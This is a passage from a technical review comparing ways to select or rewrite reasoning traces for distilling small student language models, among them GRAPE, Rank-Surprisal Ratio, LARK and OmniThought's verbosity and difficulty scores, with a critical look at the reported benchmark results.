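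In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) proposed GRAPE, a method that collects several responses to each prompt and selects the one with the highest probability under the student model, measured before fine-tuning. They reason that fine-tuning uses little data compared with the student's original training, so unfamiliar text can distort what the model has already learned.

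The first controlled experiment with GRAPE used responses from several models to about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic prompts, filtered by their answers, to fine-tune four students. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7% on the test benchmarks when trained on GRAPE's selection, 42.9% when trained on responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the strongest teacher, and 39.4% when trained on three times as many randomly chosen responses. The other three students also did best with GRAPE, by smaller margins.

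These were ordinary step-by-step solutions, far shorter than a reasoning model's traces. Even with these, Zhang and colleagues found that more familiar solutions did not always help. When they trained base models on solutions written by a fine-tuned copy of the same model, which should be highly familiar, the models did worse than when trained on the original dataset. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 36.8% to 29.4%. The researchers attribute the decline to a loss of diversity in the solutions.

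Fine-tuning on a trace also barely changes the student if it already gives each token a high probability, however good the reasoning is. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is $p-1$, which is almost zero when $p$ is 99%.

Very unlikely text produces large gradients, but a student may not learn a general skill from them. With a few thousand examples, it may memorise odd phrases or imitate a terse style without being able to do the omitted steps. Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen-2.5-7B fit this account. Training on traces from Magistral-Small, which had the lowest average surprisal (0.55), gave a final accuracy of 47.6%. Accuracy was 52.0% with traces from Qwen-3-8B (surprisal 0.65) and 42.7% with those from GPT-OSS-20B (1.36). But moderate surprisal doesn't guarantee a good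 result. Traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen-3-235B both had surprisal close to 0.8, but gave accuracies of 52.0% and 45.0% respectively.

Local Naturalness, which Just, Ko and Jia proposed in 2025, splits the trace into sentence-length steps and measures the likelihood the student assigns to each step given only the problem and a few preceding steps. Thousands of tokens in a teacher's style make even an unusual style predictable, and the short window may help by reducing this effect. The implementation in *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a window of four steps and needs about five times as much model computation as GRAPE.

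### The Rank-Surprisal Ratio

Yang and colleagues looked for traces that are unlikely overall but whose tokens are still among the student's leading choices. A token's rank is its position when all possible next tokens are sorted by probability, with 1 for the most probable. Their Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR) divides the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

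Here $p_k$ is the probability the student gives to token k and $r_k$ is the token's rank. The limit of 100 stops a few very unlikely tokens from dominating the sum. A lower RSR is better.

The table works this out for three hypothetical traces of two tokens each.

| Trace | Probabilities | Ranks | Average surprisal | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.8 | 1 and 1 | 0.16 | 6.1 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.05 | 1 and 3 | 1.55 | 1.3 |
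| C | 0.9 and 0.0005 | 1 and 80 | 3.85 | 10.5 |

GRAPE would select trace A, which is close to what the student would generate. RSR selects trace B because its second token is improbable but still ranks third among the student's predictions. Trace C has the highest surprisal, but its second token ranks so low that its ratio is higher than trace B's.

RSR divides the total rank by the total surprisal, which gives surprising tokens much more weight than averaging each token's ratio would. The two tokens in trace B have ratios of 9.5 and 1.0, with an average of 5.2, and most of that comes from the token from which the student has almost nothing to learn. When Yang and colleagues averaged the individual ratios instead, RSR's correlation with the students' results fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

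That 0.86 is a rank correlation across the 11 teachers, averaged over the five students. It relates the score of a teacher's traces to the student's accuracy after training on them. The table compares it with the correlations for other scores. All values are absolute, so a higher number always means a closer relationship.

| Score | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 0.86 |
| Keyword score | 0.65 |
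| Average rank | 0.59 |
| Token count | 0.53 |
| Quality rated by a model judge | 0.52 |
| Average surprisal in local context | 0.51 |
| Average surprisal, as in GRAPE | 0.49 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 0.23 |

The keyword score works surprisingly well for such a crude measure. It combines the length of a trace with the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore", and doesn't involve the student.

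RSR's lead is partly due to three teachers. The two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote much shorter traces than the others, averaging about 2,600 to 3,800 tokens against at least 8,800. They had the worst RSR for every student and usually gave the worst results. Without them, the average correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.7, which is still useful but uncertain because only eight teachers remain. The correlation across all the teachers also depends on where the ranks are capped. It is 0.82 with a limit of 500 and 0.70 with a limit of 50.

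Yang and colleagues then used the scores to choose one trace per problem from 33 candidates, three from each teacher. Averaged over the five students, accuracy was 44.0% with random choice, 45.1% with the lowest surprisal, 48.5% with the judge's quality rating and 51.3% with the lowest RSR. Most of this gain probably comes from finding a good teacher. Between 45% and 77% of the selected traces came from QwQ-32B, and each student's accuracy after training on the selected traces was within about 1.5 points of its accuracy after training on the best single teacher's traces. Removing traces with wrong answers before applying RSR didn't help, so such traces can apparently be useful examples.

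### LARK

Yu, Zhao and colleagues define a learnable trace as one on which the student's training loss falls quickly. If L is the loss, continuous gradient descent reduces it at a rate of $\rho L$, where

$$\rho=\frac{\|\nabla L\|^2}{L}$$

and $\nabla L$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Computing this for every trace would be expensive, so their method, LARK, estimates how much giving trace k more weight would raise ρ at the start of training. For comparing traces of the same problem, the estimate simplifies to

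$$g_k\propto 2e_k-\bar{\rho}\,\ell_k$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the trace's average surprisal. The error $e_k$ is the average squared distance between the student's predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction, and $\bar{\rho}$ is all candidates' total error divided by their total surprisal. A higher score is better.

The squared error is largest when the student is confidently wrong. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 10%. The error is 1.62 if the other 90% goes to a single wrong token, and 0.82 if it is spread evenly over 90 wrong tokens. Surprisal is 2.3 in both cases, so LARK favours the first. RSR favours the second because the right token ranks first there, rather than second. Yu, Zhao and colleagues describe the two methods as picking up similar near misses, but the methods can differ on which near miss is more valuable.

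LARK and GRAPE differ more sharply. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the correct token had an average probability of 0.28 in the traces LARK selected, compared with 0.45 across all candidates, so LARK selects less familiar text.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods using Yang and colleagues' pool of 33 traces per problem. The table shows average results across AIME 2024, AMC (an easier competition), GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. A problem counts as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

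| Selection | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4 | 21.0 | 32.8 |
| GRAPE | 46.4 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Local Naturalness | 49.5 | 22.8 | 33.5 |
| RSR | 50.9 | 22.5 | 32.4 |
| LARK | 58.0 | 26.3 | 41.1 |

LARK's lead is large, but the GPQA scores inflate it. Guessing at random five times per question would score 76% on that benchmark. Every model in the comparison scored lower, so a higher score could mean that a model varies its answers more or puts them in the required format more often. With GPQA excluded, LARK still leads, and RSR moves ahead of random choice. On the three mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 32.6% with LARK, 29.5% with Local Naturalness, 27.5% with RSR and 25.6% with random choice.

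The two papers also disagree about which teachers are good. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between a teacher's average LARK score and the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B on AMC after training on that teacher's traces. Both GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus had high scores and good results, but they were the three worst teachers for the same student in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which used the same traces. Yu, Zhao and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, while Yang and colleagues averaged accuracy over four attempts. Yang and colleagues also trained for twice as many epochs, at a higher learning rate. Short traces might produce students that succeed occasionally but unreliably, which would explain part of the conflict. The ranking of RSR and LARK remains uncertain until someone repeats both evaluations with one training recipe.

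GRAPE did poorly in both papers on long traces, despite its success with ordinary solutions. Choosing the most likely text seems to be a poor rule for teaching long reasoning.

### Cost, reuse and blind spots

Scoring traces with the student takes little compute. Yang and colleagues needed one GPU-hour to compute RSR for 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces with an 8-billion-parameter student, and 12 GPU-hours to have a 32-billion-parameter judge rate the traces' quality. Like RSR, GRAPE and LARK need only one pass per trace. The judge for CD also has 32 billion parameters and reasons before it answers, so it probably needs at least as much compute as Yang and colleagues' judge.

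A CD score can be reused for every student, however, whereas student-based scores are supposed to be recomputed for each one. At Yang and colleagues' rates, scoring 2 million traces would take about 400 GPU-hours per student with a student-based score, or 4,800 GPU-hours once with the judge. The judge would use less GPU time only for more than 12 students. OmniThought already includes the CD scores, so anyone who downloads it can skip that computation.

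Student-based scores may be reusable across students, even though they are designed for a particular one. When Yang and colleagues computed RSR with Qwen-3-14B for all five students, the correlation with results fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. Much of what makes a trace suitable was therefore common to these students, though four of them are Qwen models. This is mildly encouraging for CD, because a single score per trace can work fairly well if it measures the right thing.

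CD can miss unfamiliar wording, skipped steps and anything else that makes a simple method hard to learn from a particular text. All of these affect RSR and LARK, but the scores don't show which one is the cause. One difficult idea also hardly changes an average over thousands of tokens. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token trace have a surprisal of 8 instead of 1, the average rises by 0.014.

In all the student-based measures, the student also sees the teacher's earlier text before predicting each token. A student may find every line of a proof predictable after reading the line before, yet be unable to produce the proof alone. CD's prompt does ask about reproducing a trace as well as following it, but a judge has to guess the answer. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yu, Zhao and colleagues included CD in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether its focus on methods makes up for leaving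 out the student.

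## Selecting training examples by verbosity and difficulty

The main evidence for RV and CD is how well student models perform after training on traces selected with them. Cai and colleagues tested this in SFT experiments with OmniThought, on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### Building OmniThought

Cai and colleagues took problems from public collections in mathematics, programming and science, and removed duplicates and problems that closely resembled those in their test benchmarks. They then used three teacher models, DeepSeek-R1, its later version R1-0528 and QwQ-32B, to generate several reasoning traces for each problem.

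The researchers checked answers by running programs on test cases, and by using a mixture of fixed rules and a model judge for mathematics and science. The judge also separately assessed whether the reasoning was logically sound. The researchers discarded traces with wrong answers, but could keep and label those with right answers and flawed reasoning, because these might serve as negative examples in other kinds of training.

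The result is 708,000 problems with about 2.06 million traces, or 2.9 per problem, so a developer who selects by RV or CD usually chooses among two or three traces.

In the May 2025 version of the paper, Cai and colleagues describe a simpler process with two teachers and two problem collections, and don't mention removing problems that overlap with the benchmarks. Yet the number of problems is the same in both versions, as are nearly all the experimental scores that appear in both, so it is unclear which form of the dataset the experiments used. Any overlap with the benchmarks would affect comparisons with other groups' models more than comparisons between two selections from OmniThought.

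### Short, medium and long traces

For the first experiment, Cai and colleagues picked 10,000 problems that each had a short, a medium and a long trace as measured by RV. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on the short, medium and long traces, using the same problems and settings.

The students picked up the verbosity of their training traces. On GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, all three were about equally accurate, though accuracy fell slightly as outputs got longer. The medium student did best on MATH-500 and the long student did best on AIME 2024. These results are less noisy than most in the paper because each question has 32 sampled answers.

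This is better evidence than a correlation between length and accuracy, because the experimenters decided which student saw which traces. It supports the view that reasoning should be longer for harder problems. It doesn't show what in the long traces helped, since they probably also contained more checks and more changes of approach.

The reported grouping seems hard to reconcile with how RV is calculated, though. Cai and colleagues say that adjacent groups differ by more than 3 RV points. RV is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the short traces must score 0 or 1, the medium ones 4 or 5, and the long ones 8 or 9. But RV is the average of a judge's rating and a length term, and an RV of 0 or 1 requires a length term below 3 even if the judge's rating is 0. If trace lengths in the dataset span 32,000 tokens, only traces within about 30 tokens of the shortest have a length term that low. It seems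 very unlikely that 10,000 problems each have such a trace. Perhaps the researchers grouped the traces by the judge's rating alone, in which case the experiment tests that rating and not the full score.

Each student also trained at the same level of verbosity on every problem. Cai and colleagues conclude that developers should match verbosity to each problem's difficulty, but they didn't test this by training a student on short traces for easy problems and long traces for hard ones.

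### Choosing one trace per problem

In the second experiment, Cai and colleagues drew another 10,000 problems, each with at least four traces whose RV and CD scores both varied by more than 4 points. They compared four ways of choosing one trace per problem: at random, by closeness to an RV of 3–5, by closeness to a CD of 0–6, and by both criteria with equal weight. The student was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

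| Selection | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.67 | 80.6 | 36.36 | 31.31 | 41.24 |
| RV | 26.67 | 83.2 | 40.40 | 34.44 | 46.18 |
| CD | 33.33 | 83.8 | 39.90 | 36.10 | 48.28 |
| Both | 36.67 | 84.4 | 40.91 | 36.59 | 49.64 |

Selecting examples by both verbosity and difficulty scores beat random selection by 8.4 points on average. AIME accounts for 5.0 of those points, with 11 problems solved instead of 5. The average gain on the other benchmarks is 4.5 points.

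The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/30 and the GPQA scores are all multiples of 1/198, which is consistent with each student answering each question once. Scores from single attempts are noisy, but random choice came last on all four benchmarks and the combined selection came first on all four, which would be unlikely if selection had no effect on the student. However, the paper reports only one training run per strategy, and a lucky run could raise all of a student's scores together.

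Cai and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that CD matters more than RV. CD led by two problems on AIME, three on MATH-500 and 1.7 points on LiveCodeBench, while RV led by one question on GPQA. Without AIME, the averages differ by 0.6 points.

The gain over random choice probably overstates what a developer would get from the whole dataset. The experiment used only problems with at least four very different traces, so random choice was more likely to pick an unsuitable trace than it would be on a typical OmniThought problem. The 2025 version calls the two target ranges "empirically suitable" for a 7-billion-parameter model but doesn't describe the test behind them. If the researchers chose the ranges using the same benchmarks, that would also inflate the gain.

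Two simpler explanations are also possible. Selecting by CD may have changed how many traces came from each teacher, which could matter because the choice of teacher accounted for most of the gain from the Rank-Surprisal Ratio in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Or the selection may have favoured shorter traces, since CD and RV tend to rise together. A student trained on the shortest correct trace for each problem would have been a useful comparison.

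### A rule that depends on the student

For their released models, Cai and colleagues replaced the fixed ranges with a rule that depends on the student's capacity, $\mu_{CD}$. This is a number on the CD scale that the developer chooses. The rule gives each trace two marks:

$$f_1=M-\max(0,\;S_{CD}-\mu_{CD}),\qquad f_2=G-|S_{CD}-S_{RV}|$$

Here $S_{CD}$ and $S_{RV}$ are the trace's scores, M is the largest distance between $\mu_{CD}$ and the CD of any trace for that problem, and G is the largest gap between CD and RV among those traces. The first mark penalises traces that are too hard for the student. The second penalises traces whose difficulty and verbosity don't match, on the grounds that difficult solutions usually need more explanation. Dividing each mark by its total over the problem's traces gives two sets of shares, and the probability of selecting a trace is

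$$\Pr=\beta\,\frac{f_1}{\sum f_1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{f_2}{\sum f_2}$$

with β set to 0.5, so that both rules count equally.

The table shows an example with one problem, three traces and a student with $\mu_{CD}=5$. The CD scores are 1, 1 and 3 points away from 5, so M is 3. The gaps between CD and RV are 3, 0 and 3, so G is also 3.

| Trace | CD | RV | $f_1$ | Share | $f_2$ | Share | Probability |
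|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trace B is the most likely choice, even though it exceeds the student's capacity, because its verbosity matches its difficulty. The matching rule doesn't give traces a higher score for being concise. A trace with a CD and an RV of 8 gets the full score, so the success of the 3–5 range in the previous experiment doesn't support this rule.

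The difficulty rule doesn't favour traces at the student's level either. It treats every trace at or below $\mu_{CD}$ alike, so a CD of 0 counts the same as a CD of 5 when $\mu_{CD}$ is at least 5. The penalty for a hard trace also depends on the problem's other traces. If a problem has two traces, with CDs of 5 and 7, the one with a CD of 7 gets none of the difficulty share. Adding a third trace with a CD of 0 raises that share to 3/13, or 23%.

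When a problem has only two traces, the matching rule gives its whole share to the trace with the smaller gap, even if the difference is tiny. If the gaps are equal, both marks are zero and the formula is undefined. Cai and colleagues don't explain what their sampler does in that case.

### Varying the capacity

Cai and colleagues looked for the best value of $\mu_{CD}$ by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on examples selected with each of four values, and on the full dataset. The averages cover the same four benchmarks as before.

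| Training set | 7B average | 7B, AIME problems solved | 32B average | 32B, AIME problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 55.5 | 13 | 72.8 | 21 |
| $\mu_{CD}=3$ | 44.2 | 7 | 65.1 | 17 |
| $\mu_{CD}=5$ | 63.4 | 17 | 74.8 | 22 |
| $\mu_{CD}=7$ | 59.5 | 14 | 77.6 | 24 |
| $\mu_{CD}=9$ | 57.8 | 13 | 74.9 | 22 |

The smaller student did best at 5 and the larger one at 7, as expected if difficulty should match capacity. Excluding AIME leaves the best settings unchanged but reduces the gains over training on the full dataset from 7.9 points to 6.0 for the smaller student and from 4.8 to 2.9 for the larger one. Both students also wrote shorter outputs than their counterparts trained on the full dataset.

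At $\mu_{CD}=9$, no trace can exceed the student's capacity, so only the matching rule, not the difficulty rule, distinguishes between traces. Training at this setting beat training on the full dataset by 2.3 points for the 7B model and 2.1 for the 32B model. Limiting difficulty added another 5.6 and 2.7 points, respectively, at the best settings.

The collapse at $\mu_{CD}=3$ is harder to explain. The smaller student scored 19 points less than at 5, and 11 less than with no selection. Yet the formula gives similar probabilities at 3 and 5. If a problem has traces with CDs of 4, 5 and 6, the difficulty shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 when $\mu_{CD}$ is 5, and 0.67, 0.33 and 0 when it is 3. Since the matching rule supplies half of each probability and doesn't depend on $\mu_{CD}$, no trace's probability changes by more than 0.08.

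The training sets probably differed in some other way, and size is an obvious candidate. The sampler can take several traces for a problem when several have high probabilities, and Cai and colleagues don't report how many traces each setting produced. If the result holds for training sets of equal size, it is safer to set the capacity too high than too low, because the smaller student lost only 3.9 points with the capacity set at 7 instead of 5.

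The researchers chose the best setting on the same benchmarks they used to report success, which biases the results in its favour. Choosing the setting on one set of problems and testing it on another would remove this bias. They also trained Qwen3-8B with the setting at 5, and it averaged 77.8, but without a Qwen3-8B trained on the full dataset for comparison, we can't tell how much the selection helped.

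They also describe the best settings as consistent with the CD ratings of the R1-Distill models' own traces, which rose with model size. The order matches, but only two sizes can be compared. The two versions of the paper give identical averages for these ratings but name different judges, QwQ-32B in 2025 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2026, so it is unclear whether the ratings are on the same scale as the scores in the dataset.

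### Comparisons between experiments

Cai and colleagues also varied the amount of training data while keeping the selection criteria and training settings the same. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 42.7 with 100,000 traces to 53.8 with 500,000 and 58.6 with 1.1 million. The last 200,000 traces added only half a point, so they recommend using fewer than a million.

These figures are inconsistent with those from the other experiments. All are well below the 63.4 that the same student reached in the capacity experiment. In the comparison of four strategies, 10,000 selected traces gave an average of 49.6, more than the 48.3 that 300,000 gave here. Different training settings may explain this. The strategy experiment used a learning rate of 0.00001 for three epochs, while the released 7B model used 0.00008 for five, and the paper doesn't list the settings for the test of dataset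 size. The discrepancies are about as large as the gains from selection, so only comparisons within a single experiment are informative.

The same caution applies to comparisons with other groups' models. The table lists the average scores Cai and colleagues report for models built on Qwen2.5.

| Model | Reasoning traces or samples used | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | – | 65.3 |
| s1.1 | about 1,000 | – | 66.8 |
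| OpenThinker | about 114,000 | 49.1 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | about 800,000 | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1.1 million | 60.8 | 76.0 |
| OmniThought, selected | not reported | 63.4 | 77.6 |

The OmniThought models score higher, but the others differ in data, training set size and recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scores. LIMO and s1.1 tested how much a model could learn from very few examples. OpenThinker2 is the closest comparison because OmniThought draws on its training collection. OpenThinker2-7B scored 5.3 points higher than the 7B student trained on the full OmniThought dataset. Either the unselected traces did harm or the OmniThought training recipe suited the full dataset badly. In the second case, part of the gain from selection is due to a weak baseline.

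OmniThought's lead over DeepSeek's distilled model at 7B also depends on whose measurements of the DeepSeek model one uses. Cai and colleagues report scores of 89.6 on MATH-500 and 47.3 on GPQA-Diamond, while *NaturalThoughts*, by Li, Emad and colleagues, reports 92.8 and 49.1. Substituting the *NaturalThoughts* scores cuts the lead from 2.8 points to 1.5.

### Smaller students and long traces

The best independent support for matching traces to students comes from Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set, using only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved.

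The teachers in the first comparison were QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote long traces with reflection and backtracking, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which wrote short ones. The teachers in the second were ordinary instruction-tuned models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives each student's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
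|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
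| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student model with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short traces, and every larger one did better when trained on long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Each student gave one answer per question, and two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gap is better supported for the smallest students. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 10.7 points lower with long traces than with short ones on MATH and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K, and both benchmarks have far more questions.

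The results for teacher size are less consistent. Both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher. When Li, Yue and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of Llama and Gemma teachers, the students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters gained in some cases and lost in others.

Besides size, knowledge of the subject seems to help a student use harder traces. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than the general model of the same size. Base models generally had larger gaps than instruction-tuned ones. The amount of training may also matter, since DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model did learn to reason at length from about 800,000 samples.

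*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for such gaps. During training, the student predicts each step from the teacher's earlier steps, but when it solves a problem alone it has to continue from its own. If its style differs from the teacher's, small deviations build up until its reasoning is unlike anything in its training. The paper therefore selects correct traces that are also "reachable", meaning that the student could plausibly have generated each step. Deviations can build up further over a long trace, which fits Li, Yue and colleagues' observation that a small student trained on long traces could repeat itself without stopping.

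Small student models can still benefit from some long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture of one long trace for every four short ones, and its average score rose to 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone. Its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 576 after training on only short traces and 3,385 after training on only long ones. They chose the proportion that did best on the test benchmarks, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

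This evidence is encouraging for OmniThought but indirect. It is strongest for students below 7 billion parameters, and Cai and colleagues trained none that small. Their main student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained 1.7 points from long traces and 6.6 from the larger teacher in Li, Yue and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model evidently doesn't need the simplest traces, though it may still benefit from avoiding the most difficult ones.

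### Side effects in deployed models

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal et al., 2026) describes similar problems in a family of Mistral models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size has an instruction-tuned version for general use and a separate reasoning version.

The team added different proportions of long reasoning traces to the SFT data for the general-purpose models. More long traces raised scores on science and mathematics benchmarks, but also led to excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking, which the team considered unnatural in a chat model. In their example, the model works through a problem about number bases with phrases such as "Wait, but let's check another way". They give no figures for the trade-off. Accuracy benchmarks don't measure this drawback, but it gives developers a reason to control verbosity even when longer traces produce more correct answers.

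Ordinary SFT on reasoning traces also made the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model brittle and verbose, with repetition and outputs that never ended. This fits the learnability gap, but the Mistral team changed what the student learned from each token rather than choosing easier traces. They trained it to match the probabilities that a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, assigned to all possible next tokens, whereas ordinary SFT uses only the token in the text. This reduced the verbosity and made the later reinforcement learning more stable. A small student's trouble with a trace may therefore come partly from how little information SFT extracts from each token, which selecting traces by CD wouldn't change.

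### Better selection or more data

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of what selection can achieve. They chose among questions, each with one DeepSeek-R1 trace, whereas OmniThought's scores are used to choose among traces for the same question. Besides the verbosity groups described earlier, they tested several other selection methods, three of which beat random selection with 10,000 examples. One favoured traces with varied reasoning strategies, one took questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed, and one favoured long traces. The last two were meant to pick out difficult questions.

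The table gives averages over GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by number of training examples.

| Selection | Llama, 10,000 | Llama, 100,000 | Llama, 500,000 | Qwen, 10,000 | Qwen, 100,000 | Qwen, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| Varied strategies | 47.3 | 51.2 | 54.8 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 57.5 |
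| Models disagree | 47.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 53.3 | 55.3 | – |
| Long traces | 47.5 | 51.4 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 55.3 | – |

The best selection beat random choice by at most 1.6 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, while using fifty times as many random examples added 7.1 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen. These figures are steadier than OmniThought's because Li, Emad and colleagues averaged 24 runs on GPQA-Diamond and 16 on MATH-500, and the other two benchmarks have thousands of questions.

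The success of long traces here is consistent with Cai and colleagues' preference for moderate ones. Long traces often come from hard questions, which may be more useful for training, but when traces for the same question are compared, the extra length may only be detours.

Li, Emad and colleagues also came closer than Cai and colleagues to testing whether verbosity should match the problem. They trained the Llama student on full traces for questions where the two models disagreed and on only DeepSeek-R1's final response for the rest, so 36% of the examples had a full trace. When told to think carefully, this student scored 38.9% on GPQA-Diamond with about 7,600 tokens per answer, against 37.6% and 8,700 tokens for a student trained entirely on full traces. A student trained on a random mixture with 60% full traces scored 37.5%. With standard errors of 0.5 to 0.7 points, the gain in accuracy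 is uncertain, but leaving out the reasoning on easy questions did no visible harm.

It is unclear how much of OmniThought's 8.4-point gain over random choice would remain under such repeated testing. Selection can produce gains of about that size when the candidate traces vary enough. In the experiments described earlier, selecting by Rank-Surprisal Ratio beat random choice by 7.3 points with 33 traces per problem from 11 teachers. Yang and colleagues caution that selection may achieve little when none of the available traces suits the student. OmniThought has about three traces per problem from two families of teachers, so often none will suit a small student, and a developer would then have to rewrite a trace or generate a new one.

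## Rewriting reasoning for the student and training on preferences

A reasoning trace rewritten to suit the student can serve as a training example, or it can be paired with the original to train the student to prefer the rewritten version.

### Critique, rethink, verify

Before OmniThought, Cai and colleagues built a rewriting system called Critique-Rethink-Verify (CRV). To train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they applied it to Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a public set of 17,000 problems with answers and traces from DeepSeek-R1. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, played three roles.

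1. The Critic reads a trace from the point of view of a small model and labels it easy, medium or hard. An "easy" trace leaves out details the student needs, a "medium" one is suitable, and a "hard" one has unnecessary or confusing steps.
2. The Rethinker adds the missing steps to easy traces. It simplifies hard ones by cutting redundant steps or switching to a simpler method. It sees the correct answer while it works.
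3. The Verifier judges whether the small model could reach the right answer from the rewritten trace. If not, the trace goes back to the Rethinker, and the system discards it after three failed rounds.

A rewrite that passes goes back to the Critic and joins the training set only if its new label is medium. Traces originally labeled medium go in unchanged.

In one example, the problem is to invert the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The original trace gives only the determinant, 3, and the inverse. The expanded version computes the determinant as 2 × 2 − 1 × 1, forms the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and divides it by 3.

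The "hard" label covers both padding and advanced methods, which OmniThought later scored separately as RV and CD. The student takes no part in the process. The Verifier predicts what a small model could do with a trace, and Cai and colleagues don't describe checking those predictions against the student's behaviour.

They considered using the student as its own Critic, but argued that it can't reliably grade traces it doesn't understand, just as professors, rather than students, choose course material. To test this, they trained a student on the data produced with each of four Critics. The averages in this table cover AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K, LiveCodeBench and OlympiadBench.

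| Critic | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the student) | 13.3 | 30.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.3 | 33.3 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 20.0 | 30.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 |

Plain SFT on the original traces averages 50.8 on the same benchmarks, so having the student grade its own training data was no better than not grading it. Size alone doesn't make a good Critic, since the 72-billion-parameter model did little better than the student. The best Critic was the only one trained to reason at length, and that training may help a model judge long traces.

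### How much the rewriting adds

Cai and colleagues also tested a version of CRV that sorts traces without rewriting them. It presumably trains the student only on the traces that the Critic labels medium.

| Benchmark | Plain SFT | Sorting only | Sorting and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| MATH-500 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.4 | 40.9 | 38.4 |
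| LiveCodeBench | 31.3 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Average | 54.4 | 57.2 | 56.8 |

Sorting accounts for all of the average improvement over plain SFT. Cai and colleagues note that rewriting helped on most benchmarks, but three of its four gains are 0.1 points and the fourth amounts to three more MATH-500 problems solved. Rewriting also led to five fewer correct answers on GPQA-Diamond and about ten fewer on GSM8K. They suggest the Rethinker introduced some errors.

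The table of Critics probably also shows results for sorting alone. Cai and colleagues describe that experiment as using rewritten traces, but the scores for the best Critic exactly match the "sorting only" column.

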